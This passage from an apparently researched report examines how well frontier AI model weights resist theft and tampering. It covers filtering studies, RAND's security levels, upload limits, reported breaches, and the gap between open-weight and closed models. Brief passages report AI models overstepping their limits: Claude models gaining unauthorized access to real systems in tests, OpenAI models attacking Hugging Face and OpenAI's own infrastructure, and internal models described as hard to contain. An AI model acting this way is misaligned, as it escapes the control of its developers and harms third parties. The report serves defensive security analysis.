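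In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals, took a training step in reverse on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model's predictions up to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data.

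| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and reverse steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20.4 |

The reverse steps did little damage to general abilities, though the models lost some knowledge of biology, the closest subject. An attacker still needed far less training than a new model would. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its pre-training data.

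Training on each token also costs more in a larger model. If that cost rises in proportion to model size, comparing the smallest and largest models gives a *k* of about 0.9 for filtering alone and 1.76 with the reverse steps. Starting from the post's $200 for a model of 7 billion weights, a model of 700 billion would cost about $13,000 to attack in the first case and $660,000 in the second. These figures are unreliable, because they extend a trend to a model nearly 700 times larger than any that Glarou and Jaggi trained, and because Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for their largest model. But the gap between the two figures shows how much the cost of an attack depends on *k*.

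*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Among models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data generally weakened the larger ones more on tasks involving viruses, and restoring their performance took more resources.

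Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better in larger models, but that trend might not continue. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives two reasons why the difficulty of undoing a safeguard might grow more slowly than model size. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a missing subject, and it may infer parts of the subject from related material that the filter left in.

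### A test on a frontier model

The largest model in any of these experiments had 122 billion weights, and the largest in the main filtering studies had 6.9 billion. To test a protected frontier model, an independent team would need access to it on isolated machines, a realistic budget, and permission to adapt its attacks to the defense. The team should repeat each attack and report the best result, including results from attacks that supply the model with information or use no fine-tuning. Experts should judge whether the altered model helps with realistic tasks, because multiple-choice scores have already misled researchers.

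The team should also record how well the model performs ordinary tasks throughout each attack. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing defenses, does this so that testers can see how the model changes. The defense has succeeded if fine-tuning damages the model so badly that it stops giving dangerous answers, provided the model worked properly before release.

Filtering training data is especially expensive to test because a fair comparison needs a second model trained on unfiltered data. To avoid training two frontier models, a developer could train pairs of smaller models at several sizes, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. It could then use the results to predict how much fine-tuning the full-sized model should withstand, and let the outside team check the prediction.

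The result should be a limited claim, like the ratings for safes that Qi and colleagues describe. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A rating for a model might certify that a skilled team with $1 million and three months could not restore a particular ability. Governments deciding whether a model's weights are safe to publish would need to understand, as buyers of safes do, that an attacker with more time may succeed.

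Companies could begin by describing the filters they already use. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. With those details, outside researchers could test the same filters on smaller models.

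## How well model weights are defended today

Nobody has yet shown that a safeguard inside a model's weights can stop a well-funded thief from undoing it, so companies still rely mainly on preventing theft. Most arguments about how well they do this use the SL1 to SL5 scale that RAND (2024) proposed.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the money, skill, staff and existing access they can put into an operation, then defined a security level for each class. A company reaches security level 3 (SL3) when it can probably stop attackers in the third class and any weaker ones.

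| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
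| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows, because SL4 should withstand a state's ordinary hacking, while SL5 should withstand a state that has made this theft one of its few top priorities. The security a company needs against China, for example, depends partly on how badly China wants the weights. RAND says a system at one of the lower four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to.

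These levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of attack in a single operation. RAND then placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed deeply about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a company has reached SL2 is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim about SL4 depends a good deal on which expert is judging.

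### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights and divided them into nine groups. Attackers can run their own code on the company's machines, take over legitimate accounts, break the system that controls access, or get around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less guarded server. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, a group that RAND says includes distillation. They can also eavesdrop on networks that seem closed, get into buildings, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe or threaten employees and plant their own. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

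A company can't make up for a weakness in one group of defenses by spending more on another. Better office locks, for example, would not have prevented the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date.

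Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders, so a company that has kept criminals out for years may never have faced these methods. RAND also warns against judging what a state can do by the cost of developing an attack, because a state that has already found a flaw in widely used software can exploit it again at very little cost.

### What the main controls do

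Limiting the number of accounts that can read the weights reduces risk, because an attacker can steal any such account or bribe or threaten its user. From SL3 upward, RAND recommends that people reach the weights only through software with a narrow interface that answers requests and makes copying difficult. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks narrow interfaces ease the dispute, since a researcher who can run experiments but can't copy the files is much less of a risk.

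**Two-person approval** reduces the chance that a disloyal employee leaks the weights, by the amount calculated earlier. It also protects against outsiders, because someone who has taken over one employee's account still needs a colleague to agree. The protection weakens if the colleague approves dozens of requests a day and stops reading them.

If a computer runs only approved software, a malicious program sent as an attachment won't run when an employee opens it. This control can't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program. RAND asks for a strict version of it at SL4.

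A **hardware key** is a small physical device that an employee uses along with a password to log in. It works only with the genuine website, so an attacker can't log in with what a fake login page collects. RAND expects sensitive access to require these keys from SL2 upward. They don't help once an attacker controls a computer on which the employee has already logged in.

**Isolated networks.** RAND wants companies to isolate weight storage at SL4 and to disconnect it completely from the outside world at SL5. A model that serves customers can't be entirely cut off from them, so RAND makes an exception for copies in use. For those copies, it recommends developing special hardware that would let requests in and answers out while keeping the weights inside. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the products available. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 follow-up, begins to turn SL5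 into requirements for AI data centers.

RAND assumes that some of these controls will fail, so it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers were fully independent and an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each one, two layers would let through 9% of attempts, four about 0.8% and eight fewer than one in 10,000. Real layers are rarely that independent. If the same administrator can switch off four of them, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account may be able to get past all four.

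### Slowing the weights on their way out

Brundage pointed out that weights are large enough for a limit on outbound data to delay a thief. The delay is easy to calculate:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring a full copy takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a theft could start after the staff go home and finish before midnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days. Brundage's example used 10 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

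The delay helps only if someone is watching for the transfer. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance of catching the transfer on each day it is under way. The company would then catch the 18.5-day theft about 98% of the time and the 4.4-hour theft about 4% of the time. If the daily chance were only 1%, it would catch the slower theft just 17% of the time. The SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for roughly 14 months, so 1% isn't unreasonably low for attackers that skilled.

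Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests capping the total data that can leave the servers. With a low enough cap, even an attacker who had taken over every server could not get the whole model out. The approach is attractive because a cap is much simpler to enforce than most security measures, though Redwood Research leaves open whether the approach is practical.

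Whether a cap on outgoing data is practical depends on how many people use the model. If a popular service generated a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, its ordinary answers would add up to two terabytes in less than six days. A cap below that rate would cut off customers, and an attacker who controlled the servers might use the allowance for answers to send out the weights instead. But if a dozen researchers each received 100 tokens a second around the clock, their answers would take about 13 years to reach two terabytes. A cap would therefore protect a helpful-only model in a laboratory far better than the model behind a popular app.

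This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound data, since each side's opinion is right for some models. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use.

A limit on outgoing network traffic has to cover all exits together, because a hundred exits at 10 megabits per second add up to a gigabit per second. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, since an attacker who controls the software could raise a limit set in software. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, which is one reason RAND combines it with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices.

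### What the December reviews found

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the source for the ratings was two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Rosen, the former White House official, said on the record that both companies were below full SL3.

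RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems, as Anthropic objected, and this is a serious limitation. An outside reviewer can read policies and talk to people, but can't count the accounts with access to the weights or check that a control is running. The rating could be too harsh, because companies keep some of their defenses secret and RAND accepts that a company may meet a level's goal with measures RAND doesn't list. It could also be too generous, because an outside reviewer would not have found a fault in Anthropic's weight security similar to the one in its classifiers, which failed to run on contractor traffic for eleven months without Anthropic knowing.

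Anthropic doesn't claim to be ready for the most capable states. According to Faisal, its August 2026 Risk Report put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with the state attacks mentioned earlier. So Anthropic and its critics agree that a determined state could probably steal the weights, and their dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest.

Anthropic and Rosen may disagree about SL3, where the exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" matters. RAND's definition of SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees. If "sophisticated insiders" means only trained spies, a company could exclude them and still meet most of SL3. If it includes any disgruntled engineer who knows the systems well, Anthropic has conceded part of what Rosen said. Anthropic could clear this up by stating which employees it believes it could stop.

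Mehta reports that Rosen wants tighter control of suppliers as well as the isolation and staff restrictions mentioned earlier. Rosen also wants the US government to share its expertise and its classified assessments of the threat. AI companies can't buy those assessments, and a security team that has never seen how a particular state operates has to guess what to look for.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

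Anthropic added controls against weight theft in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4. It listed more than 100 security measures, including two-person approval for access to weights, approved software only on staff computers, and preliminary limits on outbound data. It aimed these mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. As of February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, which was weaker in biology and chemistry, under less extensive protections.

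By April 2026, Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using AI agents on a scale that older access controls couldn't handle, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

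Several of the changes correspond directly to RAND's controls. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Automated accounts matter because they also hold credentials, and people are unlikely to notice one misbehaving overnight without automated monitoring. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only by routes someone has deliberately opened. Internal services must now authenticate to each other before communicating, which makes it harder for an intruder in one system to move to the next. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

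Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had returned by early summer. This gives some support to the fear that security slows a company down, although Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the same months.

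It is hard to tell how much safer the weights became, because Anthropic has not said how many accounts could reach them before or after the hardening, or how much data can still leave. The August Risk Report came out after most teams had finished the work, and it still put capable states out of scope. The hardening therefore seems to have improved Anthropic's defenses against the attackers it already planned for, without widening the range of attackers it tries to stop.

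Anthropic also disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests, because an outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had. Anthropic says its own internal security did not contribute. But it had relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. RAND calls for independent layers to guard against this sort of failure.

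### Guarding staff and offices

Much of OpenAI's visible spending has gone into people and buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes another Financial Times investigation, from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates its public and private meeting rooms. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. At Meta, other staff can't enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

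Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. It told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

RAND's experts would probably approve of turnstiles and background checks, since they agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. These measures are also easier to show a journalist than a data center's settings, so news reports probably give a lopsided picture of what companies do. An eavesdropper in a meeting room could learn a research idea or the name of an unhappy engineer, but would still need access to the machines that hold the weights to get two terabytes of them.

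### Known leaks and break-ins

The two best-known leaks of model weights involved no break-in. In early 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. RAND cites both leaks when it says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

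In both cases the developer had given a copy to outsiders, who had weaker reasons to protect it. Better defenses on the developer's own servers would not have helped. Companies don't usually give researchers copies of their strongest closed models, but they do run those models in other companies' data centers, where keeping control of the weights also depends on the host's security.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, concerned trade secrets rather than model weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Ding with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Limits on outbound data would have done little to prevent the copying, because even at 10 megabits per second, a gigabyte of documents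 can be transferred in about 13 minutes. In a later report on protecting research ideas, RAND says that ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread among so many people and files, though it thinks companies can still reduce the risk substantially.

In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with help from Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Such programs pay outsiders to find and report flaws. Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) dates the break-in to July and says the researchers took control of two employee accounts. It also links to a report that they reached OpenAI's internal code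 and left a harmless proposed change there as proof.

Harjas concludes that if a start-up can do this, a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. That seems right for code and documents, but stealing weights takes further steps that the argument leaves out. An intruder with an employee's account still has to reach the machines that hold the weights, get past any second approval, and move terabytes without anyone noticing. OpenAI has not published enough about those steps for outsiders to judge how hard they would be. The break-in is still bad for weight security, because code written by employees eventually runs on the same machines as the models, and anyone who can propose changes to that code is closer to the weights.

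In another case, testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' products. In *AI #192*, published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) called this case the scariest of a long series. An intruder can learn from messages who has access to what, though messages aren't weights either. Entry through other companies' products also illustrates why RAND treats suppliers as a separate group of risks.

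Some intrusions now come from AI models themselves. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as the company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A model that works inside a company already has some of the access that an outside attacker would spend months trying to get. RAND's 2024 list doesn't include models that attack their developer's systems unprompted, but companies now plan for this. Anthropic says it has to guard against its own models hacking their way out, as well as outsiders using AI models to break in.

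### Why no known theft is weak evidence

There is no public record of anyone breaking into a leading company and stealing the weights of its best closed model. That is more reassuring about some kinds of thieves than others.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals have stolen such a model, and believes that if they had, there would be a 90% chance of the public knowing by now, because criminals tend to sell or publish what they steal. Since no such theft has come to light, Bayes' rule lowers the 20% to about 2%:

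(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 0.024

If the thief is an intelligence agency and the chance that the public would know about the theft is 15%, the same calculation lowers the 20% only to about 17.5%. The starting figures are invented, but the difference between the two results doesn't depend much on them.

The public probably rarely learns of attacks by states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by skilled groups usually last years before anyone discovers them. A company that discovered a theft might also keep quiet, at least for a while, to avoid alarming customers or because investigators had asked it to.

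So the clean record is good evidence that criminals and pranksters have not stolen a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that states have not. It also doesn't show whether states tried and failed or never made a serious attempt, perhaps because they expected to gain too little. Anthropic believes that highly capable states are not making theft a priority, and if so, the record is almost no evidence of how strong its defenses are.

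### Hiring someone to steal the weights

The best way to find out how well a company's weights are defended would be for the company to pay skilled people to try to steal them. RAND already asks for something like this. At SL3, it asks companies to hire an elite outside team, with substantial funding and access to the designs, whose testing also covers insider threats. At SL4, it adds manual and automated attempts to extract the weights.

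A convincing test would start from several positions, since a company may be well defended against outsiders but not against its own staff. One group of testers would begin with no access, another with an ordinary employee's account, another with the access of an engineer who works on the weights, and another inside a supplier's systems. Given what happened at OpenAI, the test should also include a capable AI agent already running inside the company. The company could have the testers try to steal a meaningless file of the same size, stored next to the real weights, so that a successful theft would do no harm. The staff who watch for intruders should not know when the test will begin.

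For each starting point, the company could publish how long the testers took to reach the file, how much of it they got out, and when somebody noticed. If the testers needed three weeks to copy the file and the staff caught them on the second day, readers would learn far more about the company's security from those facts than from a rating by unnamed people. If the testers finished overnight and the staff didn't notice until the testers told them, the company would need to explain why it considered itself close to SL3.

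Passing a security test run by private testers would not prove that the company could resist a top-priority state operation, because few such testers have a state's stock of undisclosed security flaws or its power to threaten an employee's family. Former intelligence staff could narrow this gap, and a government could narrow it further by lending its own hackers.

Even before such a test, it would help if a company stated how many people and programs have standing access to its best model's weights, how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, and what share of all copies those limits cover. An outside auditor with access to the systems could confirm the figures, which would answer Anthropic's objection to the RAND assessment. A company that feared helping an attacker could publish rough ranges. RAND has outlined several ways to organize such certification.

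None of this would reveal a theft that has already happened. Companies can hide a mark in their weights to help them recognize a stolen copy, and Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried one. A mark helps only if somebody outside the thief's organization sees the copy or its answers, which a careful state could prevent. Rival intelligence services are the most likely to know about such a copy. If they told AI companies what they had seen, even in confidence, the companies would at least know whether their defenses had failed.

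## What a thief would gain from a stolen model

An attacker who can't steal a frontier model can still download an open-weight model, misuse a hosted model, or train a new model on a hosted model's answers. Skeptics say these substitutes leave a thief with little to gain, but that depends on which ability the thief wants, how soon they need it, and how many chips they can use.

### The gap in months

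To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers take the best open-weight model's score and count the days since a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on December 3 with a general index of ability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

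The general gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed fairly steady. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, put it at about three months in October 2025 in its list of findings *Open-weight models*. For the first months of 2026, it measured an average gap of four months, which is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures may be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. At that ratio, Raschka's three-month estimate would become nearly six months. But the post also says that private testers sometimes run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap.

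For hacking, the latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag is longer, at 6-7 months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cybersecurity tests on which the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, scored 165, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

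Two government bodies had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured it | What they tested | Open-weight model | Gap |
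|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

CAISI found a shorter gap for hacking than for general ability, the reverse of the autumn results. Which gap is larger therefore depends on the tests and on what each developer has trained its model to do well. But all six figures are under eight months, which supports the skeptics' claim that a stolen model's lead is short.

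### What an attacker can do in those months

A lead of a few months can still include abilities that no downloadable model has. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* examined Kimi K3, then the newest open-weight contender. In one test, models had to build the most powerful attack they could for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

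The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and the leading models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. No defenders were watching the network, so these results don't carry over directly to a well-guarded company.

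Anyone who stole a leading American model in July would therefore have gained a great deal, but much of that advantage would have lasted only weeks. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the weights after their release and concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

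Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but others also found GLM-5.3 capable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, by Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), describes a test on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It did less well at longer operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

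Skeptics can point to the release of GLM-5.3 as something close to a natural experiment. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after anyone could download a model of roughly Mythos Preview's ability. He concluded that a leak of Mythos in April would have sped up cyberattacks without causing a disaster. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument, but is "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

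The experiment is biased toward the skeptics' view because defenders had a head start. Between April and September, those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they had months to start fixing them before GLM-5.3 arrived. That head start may explain the calm after GLM-5.3's release, so the calm doesn't show that a leak in April, when those vulnerabilities were still open, would have been followed by the same calm.

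### Biology has no comparable measurement

No published study gives the biology gap in months, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. The nearest evidence comes from general science tests. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and three leading American models between 90.9% and 95.5%. On harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83%. These differences are much smaller than the one in building attacks on Chrome, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

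There is some evidence that a stolen model would add little for hacking, but almost none that it would add little for biology. When every model scores above 90% on a biology test, the test can't show which would be more useful on a difficult, months-long project. Neither set of questions measures whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though it didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

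### What attackers already get from hosted models

Attackers also misuse models that stay on a company's computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude at almost every stage. Public reporting links the operation to the group behind the SolarWinds hack. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security products detected it. Criminals also used Claude, in one case for about three weeks through a customer's stolen credentials.

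State-linked biologists also gain access to Anthropic's models, despite the company's ban on users in China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts connected with institutions of adversarial states in one 30-day period. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served a weapons program. The classifiers are designed to allow much of that work, because they target known weapons of mass harm and can't determine from a technical question whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison.

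A hosted model is therefore already enough for much harmful work. But the hackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Stolen Mythos weights would give these groups the hacking ability that Anthropic now withholds. The weights would also let them work out of Anthropic's sight, since the company could describe the Russian operation only because it ran through Anthropic's systems.

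### Copying a model through its answers

Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has measured to operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Between May and July 2026, these operators exchanged more than 151 million requests and answers with Claude. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. It also attributes 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

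This kind of copying can transfer abilities beyond the subjects the answers cover, but it does not transfer the original model's safeguards. The campaigns mostly collected answers on programming, data analysis and reasoning. In Anthropic's own experiments, training on a frontier model's answers could help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers contained little about either.

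A White House memo in April said that models distilled in secret don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skill of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Both can be right, because a developer may combine another model's answers with its own training and produce a model that is better than the original in one subject but worse in others.

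A company can also limit what others collect by distilling its model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. If Zhipu had held Fable's weights, the safeguards would not have kept it from getting that ability.

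The weights also contain far more information than the answers do. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, at four bytes of text per token, together they would take up about 1.2 terabytes, more than half the size of the two-terabyte model used as an example earlier. But they would only show how Claude answered those particular requests. A thief with the weights can see the probability the model gave to every possible next word, not just the one it chose. The thief can also ask unlimited questions, train the model further, and use abilities that nobody thought to ask about. And the thief gets a finished model, whereas a distiller still has to build and train one.

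A state whose companies already distill models on this scale would therefore gain most from stealing a model that outsiders can't query, or one whose answers on some subject are well guarded.

### The chips and people needed to run it

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but Tunguz (2026) gives 2.8 trillion weights for the open-weight Kimi K3. At one byte per weight, a common compressed format, those weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-center chips CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take 20 of them, which in practice means at least three eight-chip servers. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, the 24 chips would cost about $52,000 a month.

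A criminal gang could afford that, and one copy of the model can handle many requests at once. In UK AISI's tests, a single long attempt at the simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus, at the developers' prices. So the cost of computing would not stop a small group that had the weights and only a few targets.

Expertise is a bigger obstacle. An open-weight model usually comes with instructions, and volunteers and companies adapt public software to run it. A stolen model may have an unusual design that only its owner's software supports, so the thief might also need that software, or engineers able to rebuild it. As part of the protections it added for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has begun encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, so a thief who copied one would still need the key. A state can assign a team to these problems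 for months, but a gang would more likely wait for someone else to solve them and leak a working copy.

States want more from a model than a few attacks, and wider use takes more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Stealing weights would not change this distribution. China could easily find enough chips to run a stolen model for its intelligence services, but not enough to use it across its economy, or to speed up its own AI research, on the scale that an American company could.

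Delay also reduces a stolen model's value. If a thief needs two months to get it running, an overall lead of three months shrinks to one, and a lead of six to seven months in hacking shrinks to four or five. Small groups that can wait a year may not need to steal a model or use a data center. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

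### Models that companies haven't released

These gaps all start from models that outsiders could use or test, and a thief inside a company's systems might find a better one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August on a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other internal work. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on many of those tasks but had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, so Model 2 alone would not have changed these gaps much.

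By November the difference between internal and public models seems to have grown. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Stealing an unreleased model would put a thief further ahead than stealing a public one. If a company's best internal model were four months ahead of its best public one (an invented figure), the thief would gain about seven months on general ability instead of three. Outsiders couldn't distill the unreleased model instead of stealing it, because they can't send it requests.

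Anthropic may not know how much a thief would gain from stealing one of its models. In its August assessment, the company was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements.

### Evidence on uplift

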